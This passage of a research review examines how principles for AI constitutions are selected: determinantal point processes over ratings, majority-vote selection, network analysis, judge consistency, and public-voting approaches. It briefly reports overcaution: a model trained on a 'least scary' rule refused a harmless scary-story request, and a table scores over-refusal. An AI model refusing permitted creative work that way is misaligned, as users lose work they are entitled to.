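| Ten of the 50 drawn by the DPP | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

The DPP beat random selection by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Li and colleagues ran both methods three times, and the difference was statistically significant in all four subjects. The DPP also did better on code when they selected 20 rules instead of ten (48.1 against 46.2). When they selected texts for general training rather than for one subject, the gain nearly disappeared: the DPP averaged 43.2, random rules 42.8 and the untrained model 42.6.

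The study didn't test a DPP over text embeddings, so it doesn't show that score vectors are better than embeddings. In the nearest comparison, GPT-4 read the 50 rules and picked ten as uncorrelated. Those rules scored 51.6, 29.4, 39.6 and 44.3, lower than the DPP's in every subject. GPT-4 used only the rules' text, so this is some evidence that the ratings contain information about redundancy that the wording doesn't.

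Low correlation may not be the whole explanation, though. In medicine, the ratings from GPT-4's ten rules were less correlated than those from the ten the DPP drew (0.40 against 0.55 on the researchers' measure), but GPT-4's rules still produced a worse model. These figures come from single draws. At least one entry in the table that reports them is probably a mistake, because it lists the same ten rule numbers for film reviews and code, which have separate pools.

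### Why uncorrelated ratings help

Li and colleagues also tested the ratings directly on 50 film reviews and 50 web pages. They had GPT-4 compare every pair of texts within each set in both orders, and kept only the comparisons on which it was consistent, about 1,800 of 2,450 for the reviews and 1,000 of 2,450 for the web pages. From these they calculated a quality score for each text, which they treated as the truth. Sets of rules with less correlated ratings came closer to these scores on average, and rules from the DPP came closer than random ones at every list length. On web pages, however, very short and very long lists from the DPP did worse than four rules written by people.

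Averaging ratings from less correlated rules helps because more of their errors cancel out. If ten ratings each have the same error variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6, averaging them leaves 64% of the error variance of a single rating. With a correlation of 0.4, it leaves 46%, and with no correlation, 10%.

That is a different benefit from coverage. An average needs many estimates of one thing, in this case the quality of a text, while a constitution is supposed to contain many things that people care about separately. The test also used GPT-4's opinion as the ground truth, and the models in the main experiment were small even by 2024 standards. The results are good evidence that a determinant over score vectors can improve a rating, but little evidence on whether it finds a community's values.

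### Generous rules and noisy rules

Li and colleagues put the ratings in a matrix S, with a column for each rule, and gave the DPP the matrix SᵀS, whose entries are the dot products between columns. They didn't scale the columns to length 1 or subtract each rule's average, so the DPP favours rules with long columns, just as it favours principles with a high quality term.

Suppose one rule gives every text 0.9, while another gives half of the texts 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The squared length per text is 0.81 for the first rule and 0.41 for the second, so the DPP favours the first rule even though it doesn't rate any text above another. The damage is limited because all rules with constant ratings point in the same direction. Once one of them is on the list, the height of any other rule above it equals the length of that rule's ratings after subtracting their average. The bias therefore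 wastes about one place out of ten.

Subtracting the average, an easily missed detail of the code, can also determine whether a list contains both sides of a dispute or only one. Suppose the judge gives an answer 1 if it satisfies a principle and 0 if it doesn't. No answer gets a 1 for both the principle in favour of moral opinions and the one against them, so the dot product is zero and the pair has the highest possible score. After subtracting the averages, the correlation is −1 and the pair scores zero.

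Noise is a harder problem. If a judge can't apply a rule, the ratings are partly arbitrary, and arbitrary ratings don't correlate with anything. Two useful rules with a correlation of 0.6 have a squared area of 0.64, while a useful rule and a random one have a squared area of 1, so the DPP favours the pair with the random rule. If the table lists them correctly, the rules that the DPP drew for film reviews include "represent a balanced variety of genres" and "be unique with no duplicates in the dataset", and nobody can judge either from a single text. This is the same problem as with outlier sentences, but here the outlier is a rule with meaningless ratings.

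One remedy is to check that a principle is useful before rewarding it for being different from the others. Shen and colleagues' method adds new criteria only if they help to pick the preferred answer, removes redundant ones, and gives less weight to those that remain correlated. For principles about values, however, someone still has to decide whose preferences count as correct.

### Votes that correct one another

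Clifford and colleagues selected principles by their votes without using a determinant. They started with an empty list and repeatedly added the principle that most improved the majority vote's accuracy on the training data, until they had 30.

The procedure tends to favour variety because adding a near-copy of a principle rarely corrects any mistakes. Suppose three principles each pick the preferred answer in seven comparisons out of ten. If they are all wrong in the same three comparisons, their majority vote is also right in seven. If one is wrong in comparisons 1 to 3, another in 4 to 6 and the last in 7 to 9, the majority vote is right in all ten.

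The researchers compared this with ranking principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes. They tested both methods on a set of principles that a model had written in one attempt and on a refined set. To produce the refined set, the procedure removed weak principles, and a model rewrote mediocre ones after seeing examples of their mistakes. The figures are averages over 18 combinations of dataset and model.

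| Principles | How selected | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | By majority vote | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| First attempt | One at a time | 66.8% | 62.7% |
| Refined | By majority vote | 70.8% | 65.8% |
| Refined | One at a time | 69.4% | 65.9% |

The lists chosen by majority vote had fewer near-duplicates, though in one of them the first and tenth principles are both about giving correct and complete information. On new data, every difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. Most of the advantage on the training data was overfitting, meaning the procedure had found principles that suited those particular comparisons.

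Rare principles can easily cause overfitting. In the run where half of the 30 principles applied to at most about two training comparisons each, the median accuracy was 100% on the training data and about 60% on new data. The principle about "more specific hashtags" also came from a majority-vote list, so judging by votes doesn't keep odd principles out.

A developer also can't use accuracy to decide which of two lists better describes what people wanted. Clifford and colleagues ran the same procedure on the PRISM dataset with principles from two different models. One list was mostly about relationships, empathy and staying in character, while the other was about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on topics like cleaning and cash flow. The two lists predicted people's choices with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy. The researchers picked this pair because the accuracies were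 close, but one pair is enough to show that a good fit doesn't identify a single set of values.

### Fifteen principles from a network

Kyrychenko and colleagues came closest to applying the idea to a real constitution. They took the 58 principles of Anthropic's original constitution and had Llama 3 8B use each one to choose between two answers in each of 300 conversations from a harmlessness dataset. They recorded the choices in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each conversation and a column for each principle. Their method uses correlations between the columns and doesn't use text embeddings.

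The researchers then treated the principles as points in a network, joined by links whose strength depended on those correlations. This method comes from psychometrics, where researchers use it to shorten questionnaires. They kept a principle if it wasn't redundant with another, fell into the same group when they repeated the analysis on resampled data, and had reasonably strong links to other principles. Fifteen of the 58 met all three criteria.

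The last two tests make the network method very different from volume selection. It drops a principle whose verdicts are unlike any other's, because its links are weak, while a determinant would favour it. Dropping such principles keeps junk off the list, but it could also remove the only rule about biological weapons.

The test for redundancy left near-duplicates in the list. Under four of the 15 principles, the best answer is the one least likely to offend people from non-western or less industrialised cultures, and the four differ only slightly in wording. The two principles that mention privacy were not selected, nor were those about medical, legal and financial advice. The four cultural principles probably supported one another in the network, and noise in a small judge's choices may have made them look less redundant than they are.

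This also changes how much weight each concern gets. Kyrychenko and colleagues drew principles at random when they trained a model on the full constitution, so the four cultural principles, which express the most repetitive idea, came up in about 7% of cases. Drawing at random from the short list would raise that to about 27%, nearly quadrupling the idea's weight, even though the list was selected to remove redundancy.

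The benchmark scores showed no sign of a problem. In the table, "jailbreak" means resistance to attempts to get around a model's safety training. "Exaggerated safety" means refusing harmless requests, so a lower score is better on that measure.

| Test | Before this training | All 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
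| Misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The short list of 15 principles did about as well as the full list of 58, and clearly better on jailbreaks. But it wasn't compared with 15 random principles, so the network may not be the reason it did well. Which principles were on the list seems to have had little effect on what the models learned. The short list leaves out the principle of caution about medical advice. Yet a judge applying that principle preferred the short-list model's answers to the original model's 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on all 58. "Humanity First" is on both lists, and both models won only about a quarter of comparisons under it. If models behave much the same whichever principles they train on, good benchmark results can't show that a list covers what people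 care about.

### How much depends on the judge

A score vector depends on both the principle and the judge applying it. Clifford and colleagues had six language models apply the same principles to the same comparisons. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same answer 72.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Refining the principles raised this only to 73.0%. When rerun, a single model matched its own earlier answers only 80.5% of the time.

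With votes of 1 and −1, the cosine is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. At these rates, two runs of one model on one principle would have a cosine of 0.61 and a squared area of 0.63. With two different models judging the same principle, the squared area would be 0.80. A volume selector that compared those vectors would treat two sets of votes on the same principle as if they came from largely different principles.

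Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. If the errors in each run are independent, the averages of two sets of five runs would have a cosine of about 0.89 and a squared area of 0.21, close to the 0.19 for "be honest" and "tell the truth". But each judgement then takes five times as much compute, and averaging doesn't remove disagreements between models.

Better judges with more concrete criteria are far more consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 three times whether an answer met a criterion written for that question. On average, only 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority of the three. A model can be consistent with itself and still disagree with other models. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria. They agreed least on the strongest of the three research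 systems tested, whose answers were presumably the hardest to fault. As chatbots improve, more comparisons will be this difficult.

A judge may also barely use the principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 test questions, each with one answer that followed a certain principle and one that didn't. Llama 3 8B picked the answer that followed the principle 90.0% of the time. When they replaced the principle with one meant for a different question, it still picked that answer 77.1% of the time. The researchers attribute this to many principles being relevant to other questions too. The model may also have often picked the answer that seemed better overall, which would make all score vectors more alike than the principles are.

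Even a perfect judge's scores for different values would be correlated, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 reports on five criteria meant to measure separate qualities, and the scores had an average correlation of about 0.60. Five criteria with that correlation have a squared volume of 0.087, compared with 1 if they were uncorrelated. Each criterion still contributed to the decision whether to accept a report, but a selector that used only the scores might drop one as redundant.

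### Principles that rarely apply

Score vectors work worst for principles about rare situations, which include some of the most serious ones. Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 pairs of answers, five involve a suicidal user and five others involve a request for help with a weapon, and each subject has its own principle. The selector's comparison of these two principles depends on how the judge handles the pairs to which they don't apply.

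| What the judge does when a principle doesn't apply | Result for the two principles | Effect on selection |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer it prefers anyway | Cosine of at least 0.98 | They look like duplicates |
| Gives full marks, since neither answer breaks the rule | Cosine of at least 0.99 | They look like duplicates |
| Records 0, and the vectors keep their lengths | Cosine of 0, but very short vectors | Selection almost always skips them |
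| Records 0, and the developer scales the vectors to length 1 | Cosine of 0 | Selection favours them as outliers |

In the first case, the two principles can differ on at most ten pairs out of 1,000, so their squared area is at most 0.04. That is well below the 0.19 for the two honesty principles, even though suicide and weapons are unrelated. In the third case, a principle that applies to 800 pairs has 160 times the squared length of one that applies to five. None of these results depends on how much the principles matter.

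A small batch makes this worse. If a principle applies to 0.5% of conversations, a random batch of 300, the number used in the network study, has a 22% chance of containing no relevant case. The answers in a relevant case also have to differ. In the study by Yazdani and colleagues, a model wrote eight answers to each question, and all eight received the same verdict on 52% to 80% of the criteria, depending on the dataset and model. Those criteria were written for the specific question, so general principles would probably separate the answers even less often.

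A developer can fix the shortage by writing test cases for each principle. Five cases for each of 1,000 principles make 5,000 cases, and applying every principle to every case takes five million judgements. Clifford and colleagues estimate that their 350,000 calls to language models cost about $250. At that rate, five million would cost roughly $3,600. Deciding which cases to include is harder. If the pool contains 50 wordings of honesty, five cases for each would make 250 cases about honesty and perhaps five about suicide, so cases about suicide would again be rare. To avoid this, the developer would have to group the principles by subject first, which the score vectors were supposed to do.

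### When all criteria measure one quality

Yazdani and colleagues start from the opposite assumption to volume selection. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats the criteria for a question like the items in an exam, all of which measure one underlying quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good answers from bad. The probability that an answer passes is

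P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and the criterion, and training updates it as new verdicts come in.

The method then judges the criteria that should reveal most about z. With u = a(z − b) and φ for the height of the bell curve, the information in a verdict is

I = a² φ(u)² / (P(1 − P))

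For a given a, this is highest when an answer has an even chance of passing. A criterion that 98% of such answers pass provides about a fifth as much. After each round of verdicts, the method updates its estimates of the answers' quality and chooses the next criterion.

Yazdani and colleagues used the verdicts to train a four-billion-parameter model. With the selected half of the criteria, the model satisfied almost as many criteria as one trained in the standard way with all of them, trailing by at most 0.1 points. Part of this result came from the new way of combining verdicts, since with it a random half of the criteria did only about half a point worse than the selected half. Judging time fell by about half in the two datasets where the researchers measured it.

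This is a sensible way to save money on judging, but it would be a poor way to choose a constitution. If most principles in a pool reward helpfulness, a privacy principle that sometimes favours the less helpful answer provides little information about the shared quality, so it would rarely be worth judging. Yazdani and colleagues say that rubrics with explicit trade-offs would need more than one quality.

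The method chooses criteria separately for each question and removes none from the rubric permanently, which would also suit principles. A developer could keep a large pool of principles and let a model find the ones that matter in each conversation, so that the rule about suicide is there when someone needs it. This works for judging answers, but it doesn't help if the aim is a document short enough for the public to read and debate.

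### Using text and judgements together

The same study contains some evidence in favour of text similarity, because similarly worded criteria were modestly more likely to give redundant verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues measured the share of pairs that were still redundant after accounting for the overall quality of the answers. Among pairs with the most similar text, this share was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than chance. Among pairs with the least similar text, it was within 0.7 points of chance.

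Comparing text and comparing judgements fail in different ways, so a developer could require two principles to be similar on both before removing one. If their embeddings and votes are both similar, as they should be for "be honest" and "tell the truth", one can probably go. If the embeddings are similar but the votes are opposite, the principles conflict and people need to settle the dispute. If the votes are similar but the embeddings are far apart, the principles may express one value in different words, or they may rarely apply and never have been tested by the batch, so someone has to read them to find out.

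A developer who worries about double counting can also keep both honesty principles and reduce their weights instead of removing one, as Shen and colleagues do with correlated criteria. Under a standard formula for combining equally accurate votes, two principles whose votes have a correlation of 0.9 each get a weight of 0.53, while a principle uncorrelated with them gets a weight of 1. The two honesty principles together then count about as much as one.

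## Whether people find their concerns in the list

Embeddings and score vectors can both reduce repetition, but neither involves asking people whether the finished list includes what they care about, and few researchers have asked. Bell and colleagues came close in January 2026, when they tested Grounded Constitutional AI, which builds a constitution from people's own words.

### Reasons and survey answers

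The method draws on two sources, HelpSteer2 and PRISM. HelpSteer2 is a dataset in which annotators compared two answers and explained their choice. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants described how AI should behave.

Written reasons help because a choice on its own is easy to misread. In one comparison, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers are polite requests for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only the choice might treat it as a preference for more detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter answer sounded dismissive, partly because it included a request to rephrase the question in English.

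The procedure works like this:

1. A language model turns each reason into general principles and splits each survey answer into separate principles.
2. An embedding model turns the principles into vectors. An algorithm groups those from the reasons by similarity, and groups those from the survey with proportionally fair clustering, which gives every large enough group of like-minded people a representative.
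3. A language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. The algorithm ranks the summaries from the reasons by how well they predict people's choices. It ranks those from the survey by how tightly their clusters are packed.
5. The top five from each source make a list of ten.

Bell and colleagues use a cluster's tightness as a proxy for consensus, but tightness mostly measures whether people used similar words. Suppose three people ask for honesty in sentences with a pairwise cosine of 0.9, and 300 people ask for privacy in sentences with a pairwise cosine of 0.5. The squared distance between any two sentences is 0.2 in the honesty cluster and 1 in the privacy cluster, so honesty ranks higher with a hundredth of the support. A cluster that mixes a demand with its negation could rank higher still, since such pairs often have cosines above 0.93.

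In one survey answer that Bell and colleagues quote, the respondent names user privacy among the most important principles, but none of the ten principles on the paper's list mentions it. The ranking may have caused the omission, or a list of ten may be too short to cover a pool that formed hundreds of clusters.

They also counted how often words from six short lists appeared in each source.

| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM survey answers |
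|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

These counts are rough. For example, "harmful" counts towards ethics and not safety. Survey answers also have more chances to match because they often describe several values, while a reason concerns one pair of answers. But words about directness were more common in the reasons, so those extra chances can't explain the whole pattern.

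The difference matters for the premise that the pool contains what people care about. If 0.7% of reasons mention fairness, a pool made from 100 of them has about an even chance of containing no mention of it, and the selection rule can only choose from what is in the pool. A pool made from 1,000 reasons would contain about seven mentions, and volume selection might well pick one because it has few close neighbours. Favouring rare sentences can therefore partly make up for a narrow source, but adding a survey is more reliable, because about a dozen of 100 survey answers would mention fairness.

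### Comparing two whole lists

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people in the United States their list of ten principles next to ten from Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from choices without using the reasons for them.

| Question | Preferred the grounded list | Preferred the inferred list | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
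| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Freedom from contradiction | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The majority who prefer the grounded list for personal use is too large to be due to chance. With 51 people, the 95% confidence interval for their share is about 68% to 89%.

The inferred list is repetitive and almost entirely about answering questions well. It contains "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic", but nothing about truth, safety or fairness. The grounded list has principles on giving accurate information, avoiding harm and acting without bias. Accuracy was the most common theme when people explained their preferences, and everyone who mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness chose the grounded list. In half of the explanations favouring the inferred list, people said it would produce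 more direct answers.

The annotators whose choices produced the inferred list cared about accuracy. A quarter of their written reasons mention it, but the list does not include it. It could have been lost when the model proposed principles or when the algorithm selected among them.

The missing concerns also seem to have affected behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 11% of the responses from the model trained on the grounded list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on a test of general knowledge, so a developer could not have detected this difference from that test alone.

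### Rating principles one at a time

A separate group of 50 people rated individual principles without seeing either list. Each person rated six, three from each list, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average personal agreement was 4.57 for the inferred principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones. The inferred principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, but only the differences on fairness and resistance to distortion were larger than their margins of error.

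The results of the two surveys are consistent if people cared about what a list left out. Few people object to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", and someone who sees it alone can't tell that the rest of the list never mentions truth. The principle about impartiality came 18th out of 20 in the single ratings, although fairness was the second most common theme when people explained which list should govern AI. A list of ten copies of "be honest" would have the same average rating as one copy, and only someone who saw the whole list would notice that it covered nothing else.

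This is a good reason to judge lists as wholes, though the surveys make the contrast look larger than it is. One group's single ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they left little room for differences, while the other group had to compare two lists directly. The groups also had different members.

Clifford and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested how well lists predict people's choices. Their refinement procedure produced principles that were individually more accurate and applied more often, but a language model using the whole list improved only from 64.5% to 65.5% accuracy. The effect of a list also depends on how a developer applies it. When a model read an unrefined list and picked an answer, it agreed with a majority vote among the same principles only 73% of the time.

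The preference for the grounded list can't be attributed to how Bell and colleagues selected principles. Half of their list came from a survey and half from written reasons, and Inverse Constitutional AI used neither source. Their method also summarised each cluster, while Inverse Constitutional AI picks one sentence from it at random. Any of these differences could have produced the result. Neither list was chosen by volume. Bell and colleagues warn against treating their selection scores as public support, and say that the people affected should discuss and ratify a list before anyone trains a model on it.

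### Choosing by votes

Collective Constitutional AI, the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, did measure public support for statements before the selection. Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements, about 38 per participant. Their votes split them into two opinion groups, one about half the size of the other.

The researchers selected the statements that scored best across both groups. Three people then independently merged statements that repeated an idea, and settled their disagreements by discussion. For example, they combined three statements about racism and sexism into one, and six about avoiding harm into three, because they kept self-harm, encouraging harm and causing harm separate. The final constitution had 75 principles.

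Votes can add information that a statement's text lacks, as some of the rejected statements show. Participants voted down "AI should be an ordained minister", which volume selection would probably select because few other sentences resemble it. They also split over two statements the researchers had supplied as examples, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. An embedding can show that these two statements are about individuals and society, but only the votes showed that neither was acceptable to both groups.

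Leaving out both statements avoids a contradiction, but then someone whose main concern is individual liberty won't find it on the list.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a related objection, that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives the smaller group some protection, but this protects only groups that the algorithm identifies. If 20 people in the smaller group of 386 all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement's score falls only from 1 to about 0.95, far above the cut-off of 0.723.

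Votes also don't measure importance. Huang and colleagues gave every selected statement equal weight, although they acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others. At least eight of the 75 principles are about truth or accuracy, and only one mentions privacy. Volume selection might have done better, since it would have been unlikely to choose both "as truthful as possible" and "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible".

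People may also agree with a principle without having thought about it much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that support for abstract principles can be shallow and can change with the wording, and suggests checking whether people give the same answer to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". A likely example of shallow support is the rule in the public constitution that the judge should choose the "least scary" response. The model trained on that constitution refused a request for a scary story about death, and participants who voted for the rule may not have had such requests in mind.

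Moderation can narrow the pool of statements before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot couldn't report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but the statement would be a serious proposal for an AI agent that can send email. A developer who reuses an old pool should therefore review the statements that moderators removed.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used the public constitution to judge models, with GPT-5.2 ranking their answers under each of the 75 principles. This gives the list more influence than the participants were told about, and the evaluation will also miss any concern the list leaves out.

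### Unusual opinions and people who feel left out

Supporters of volume selection might reply that selecting by distance includes people whom a majority would overlook, because votes favour common opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) partly tests this. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The researchers separately used embeddings to find opinions that were unusual for their topic or for the side they took.

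Of the people who felt in the minority or wrote unusual text, only about 9% did both. One person who felt in the minority wrote about using AI to talk about PTSD, but the embeddings placed this among many other opinions about AI as a source of support. Another person, who didn't feel in the minority, wrote an unusual text about using AI to ferment kombucha.

Language model summaries represented both groups somewhat worse than they represented everyone else, so unusual opinions need some protection. But a method that selects unusual text will miss most of the people who feel that others don't share their view. The study used a small embedding model and identified outliers within groups, so volume selection over a whole pool might find different people.

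Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, made the closest comparison of selection rules so far. They used votes from Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on each other's, to compare rules that favour popularity, consensus, diversity or proportional representation. One of their measures was the share of people who approved of none of the selected opinions, both overall and within political groups. No rule was best on every measure, but a new rule that combined balanced representation with diversity gave the best compromise on lists of up to about five opinions.

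The study measures diversity by comparing who voted for each opinion, so it doesn't test distance between texts. Its measure of representation would also be too easy for a constitution to satisfy. Nearly everyone approves of "be honest", so almost everyone would count as represented by a list of 30 principles that included it, even if the other 29 were useless.

### An experiment that would settle the question

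No one seems to have published a study in which people judge whether value principles selected by volume cover their concerns, but the parts of such a study already exist. *Generative Social Choice*, the 2023 paper that introduced balanced justified representation, includes a later trial in which a language model wrote five statements about abortion from the opinions of 100 people. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then matched 20 people to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally, and one felt less than well represented.

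The new sample matters because a list may suit the people who supplied the pool better than it suits others. A comparison is also necessary. In the trial, five statements that GPT-4o wrote directly from the same opinions satisfied 78 people to the same degree, so most of the success didn't depend on the more elaborate method.

For principles, the experiment would start with one pool of statements from about 1,000 people. It would keep duplicates and record who wrote each statement, since some methods depend on how common an idea is. Six methods would then each choose 30 principles from this pool: random draws, votes across opinion groups, clustering, facility location, volume selection on embeddings (the text DPP), and volume selection on score vectors (the score DPP).

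The researchers would apply the same moderation to the pool and the same light editing to every list. Otherwise the comparison would have the same flaw as the comparison between the grounded and inferred lists. They could add a version of the text DPP with a quota for each group of authors. *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* found that such quotas reduced diversity little or not at all, even when they greatly changed the make-up of the selection.

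New participants would name up to three main concerns in their own words before seeing any principles. Each would then read one list, without knowing how it was made, and mark each concern as covered, partly covered or missing. For a concern marked as covered, they would point to the principle that covers it, which makes it harder to choose that answer just to be polite. They would also mark any principle that goes against a concern, since a principle can be about the same subject but conflict with what the participant wants.

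People should judge for themselves whether the list includes their concerns. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, new participants wrote an opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. When language models rated the same summaries, the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but researchers would need human ratings to find out.

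A person's score would be the share of their concerns that the list covers, with partial coverage counting as half. The researchers would also check whether any statement in the full pool expresses each concern. If the pool covers 90% of concerns and the list covers 45%, the selection method lost half of what was available. If the pool covers only 50%, a list that covers 45% is close to the best possible, and the researchers should look for a better source of statements.

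Researchers should report the worst-served group's score alongside the average, because a list can do well on average and still fail people with disabilities or speakers of a minority language. They would have to define the groups in advance and allow for chance. Suppose a list covers 60% of concerns in each of ten groups, individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and each group has 56 participants. The lowest of the ten averages would still be about 54%, even though the list serves every group equally well. Shuffling the group labels many times would show how low the worst average tends to fall by chance.

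With the same standard deviation, detecting a five-point difference between two lists takes about 560 people per list, or about 3,400 for six lists. Bell and colleagues paid $2.50 for a ten-minute survey. At that rate, the participants would cost about $8,500 before platform fees. Testing several lists from each method would cost more, but it would reduce the risk of crediting a method for one list that did well by chance.

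A test of stability would have a language model reword every statement in the pool and people check that the meaning hadn't changed. Each method would then choose again from the reworded pool. Stability should be measured by how many ideas on the first list are also on the second, since replacing "be honest" with "tell the truth" does no harm. New participants would vote on the reworded statements, because votes may also depend on wording. Stability alone doesn't make a method good, because a method could choose the same 30 useless principles every time.

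Repeating the whole experiment with a pool made from written reasons for preferences would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the selection method. It would also show whether volume selection is more useful when the pool is narrow. Experts should separately list rare but severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because even 3,400 people may not name them among their main concerns.

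Volume selection would pass the test if the text DPP covered more of the worst-served group's concerns than clustering and facility location did, without much lower average coverage. If it did no better than random selection, developers would have little reason to use it for coverage. If it beat random selection but not clustering, the benefit would probably come from removing duplicates, which developers can do without measuring volume.
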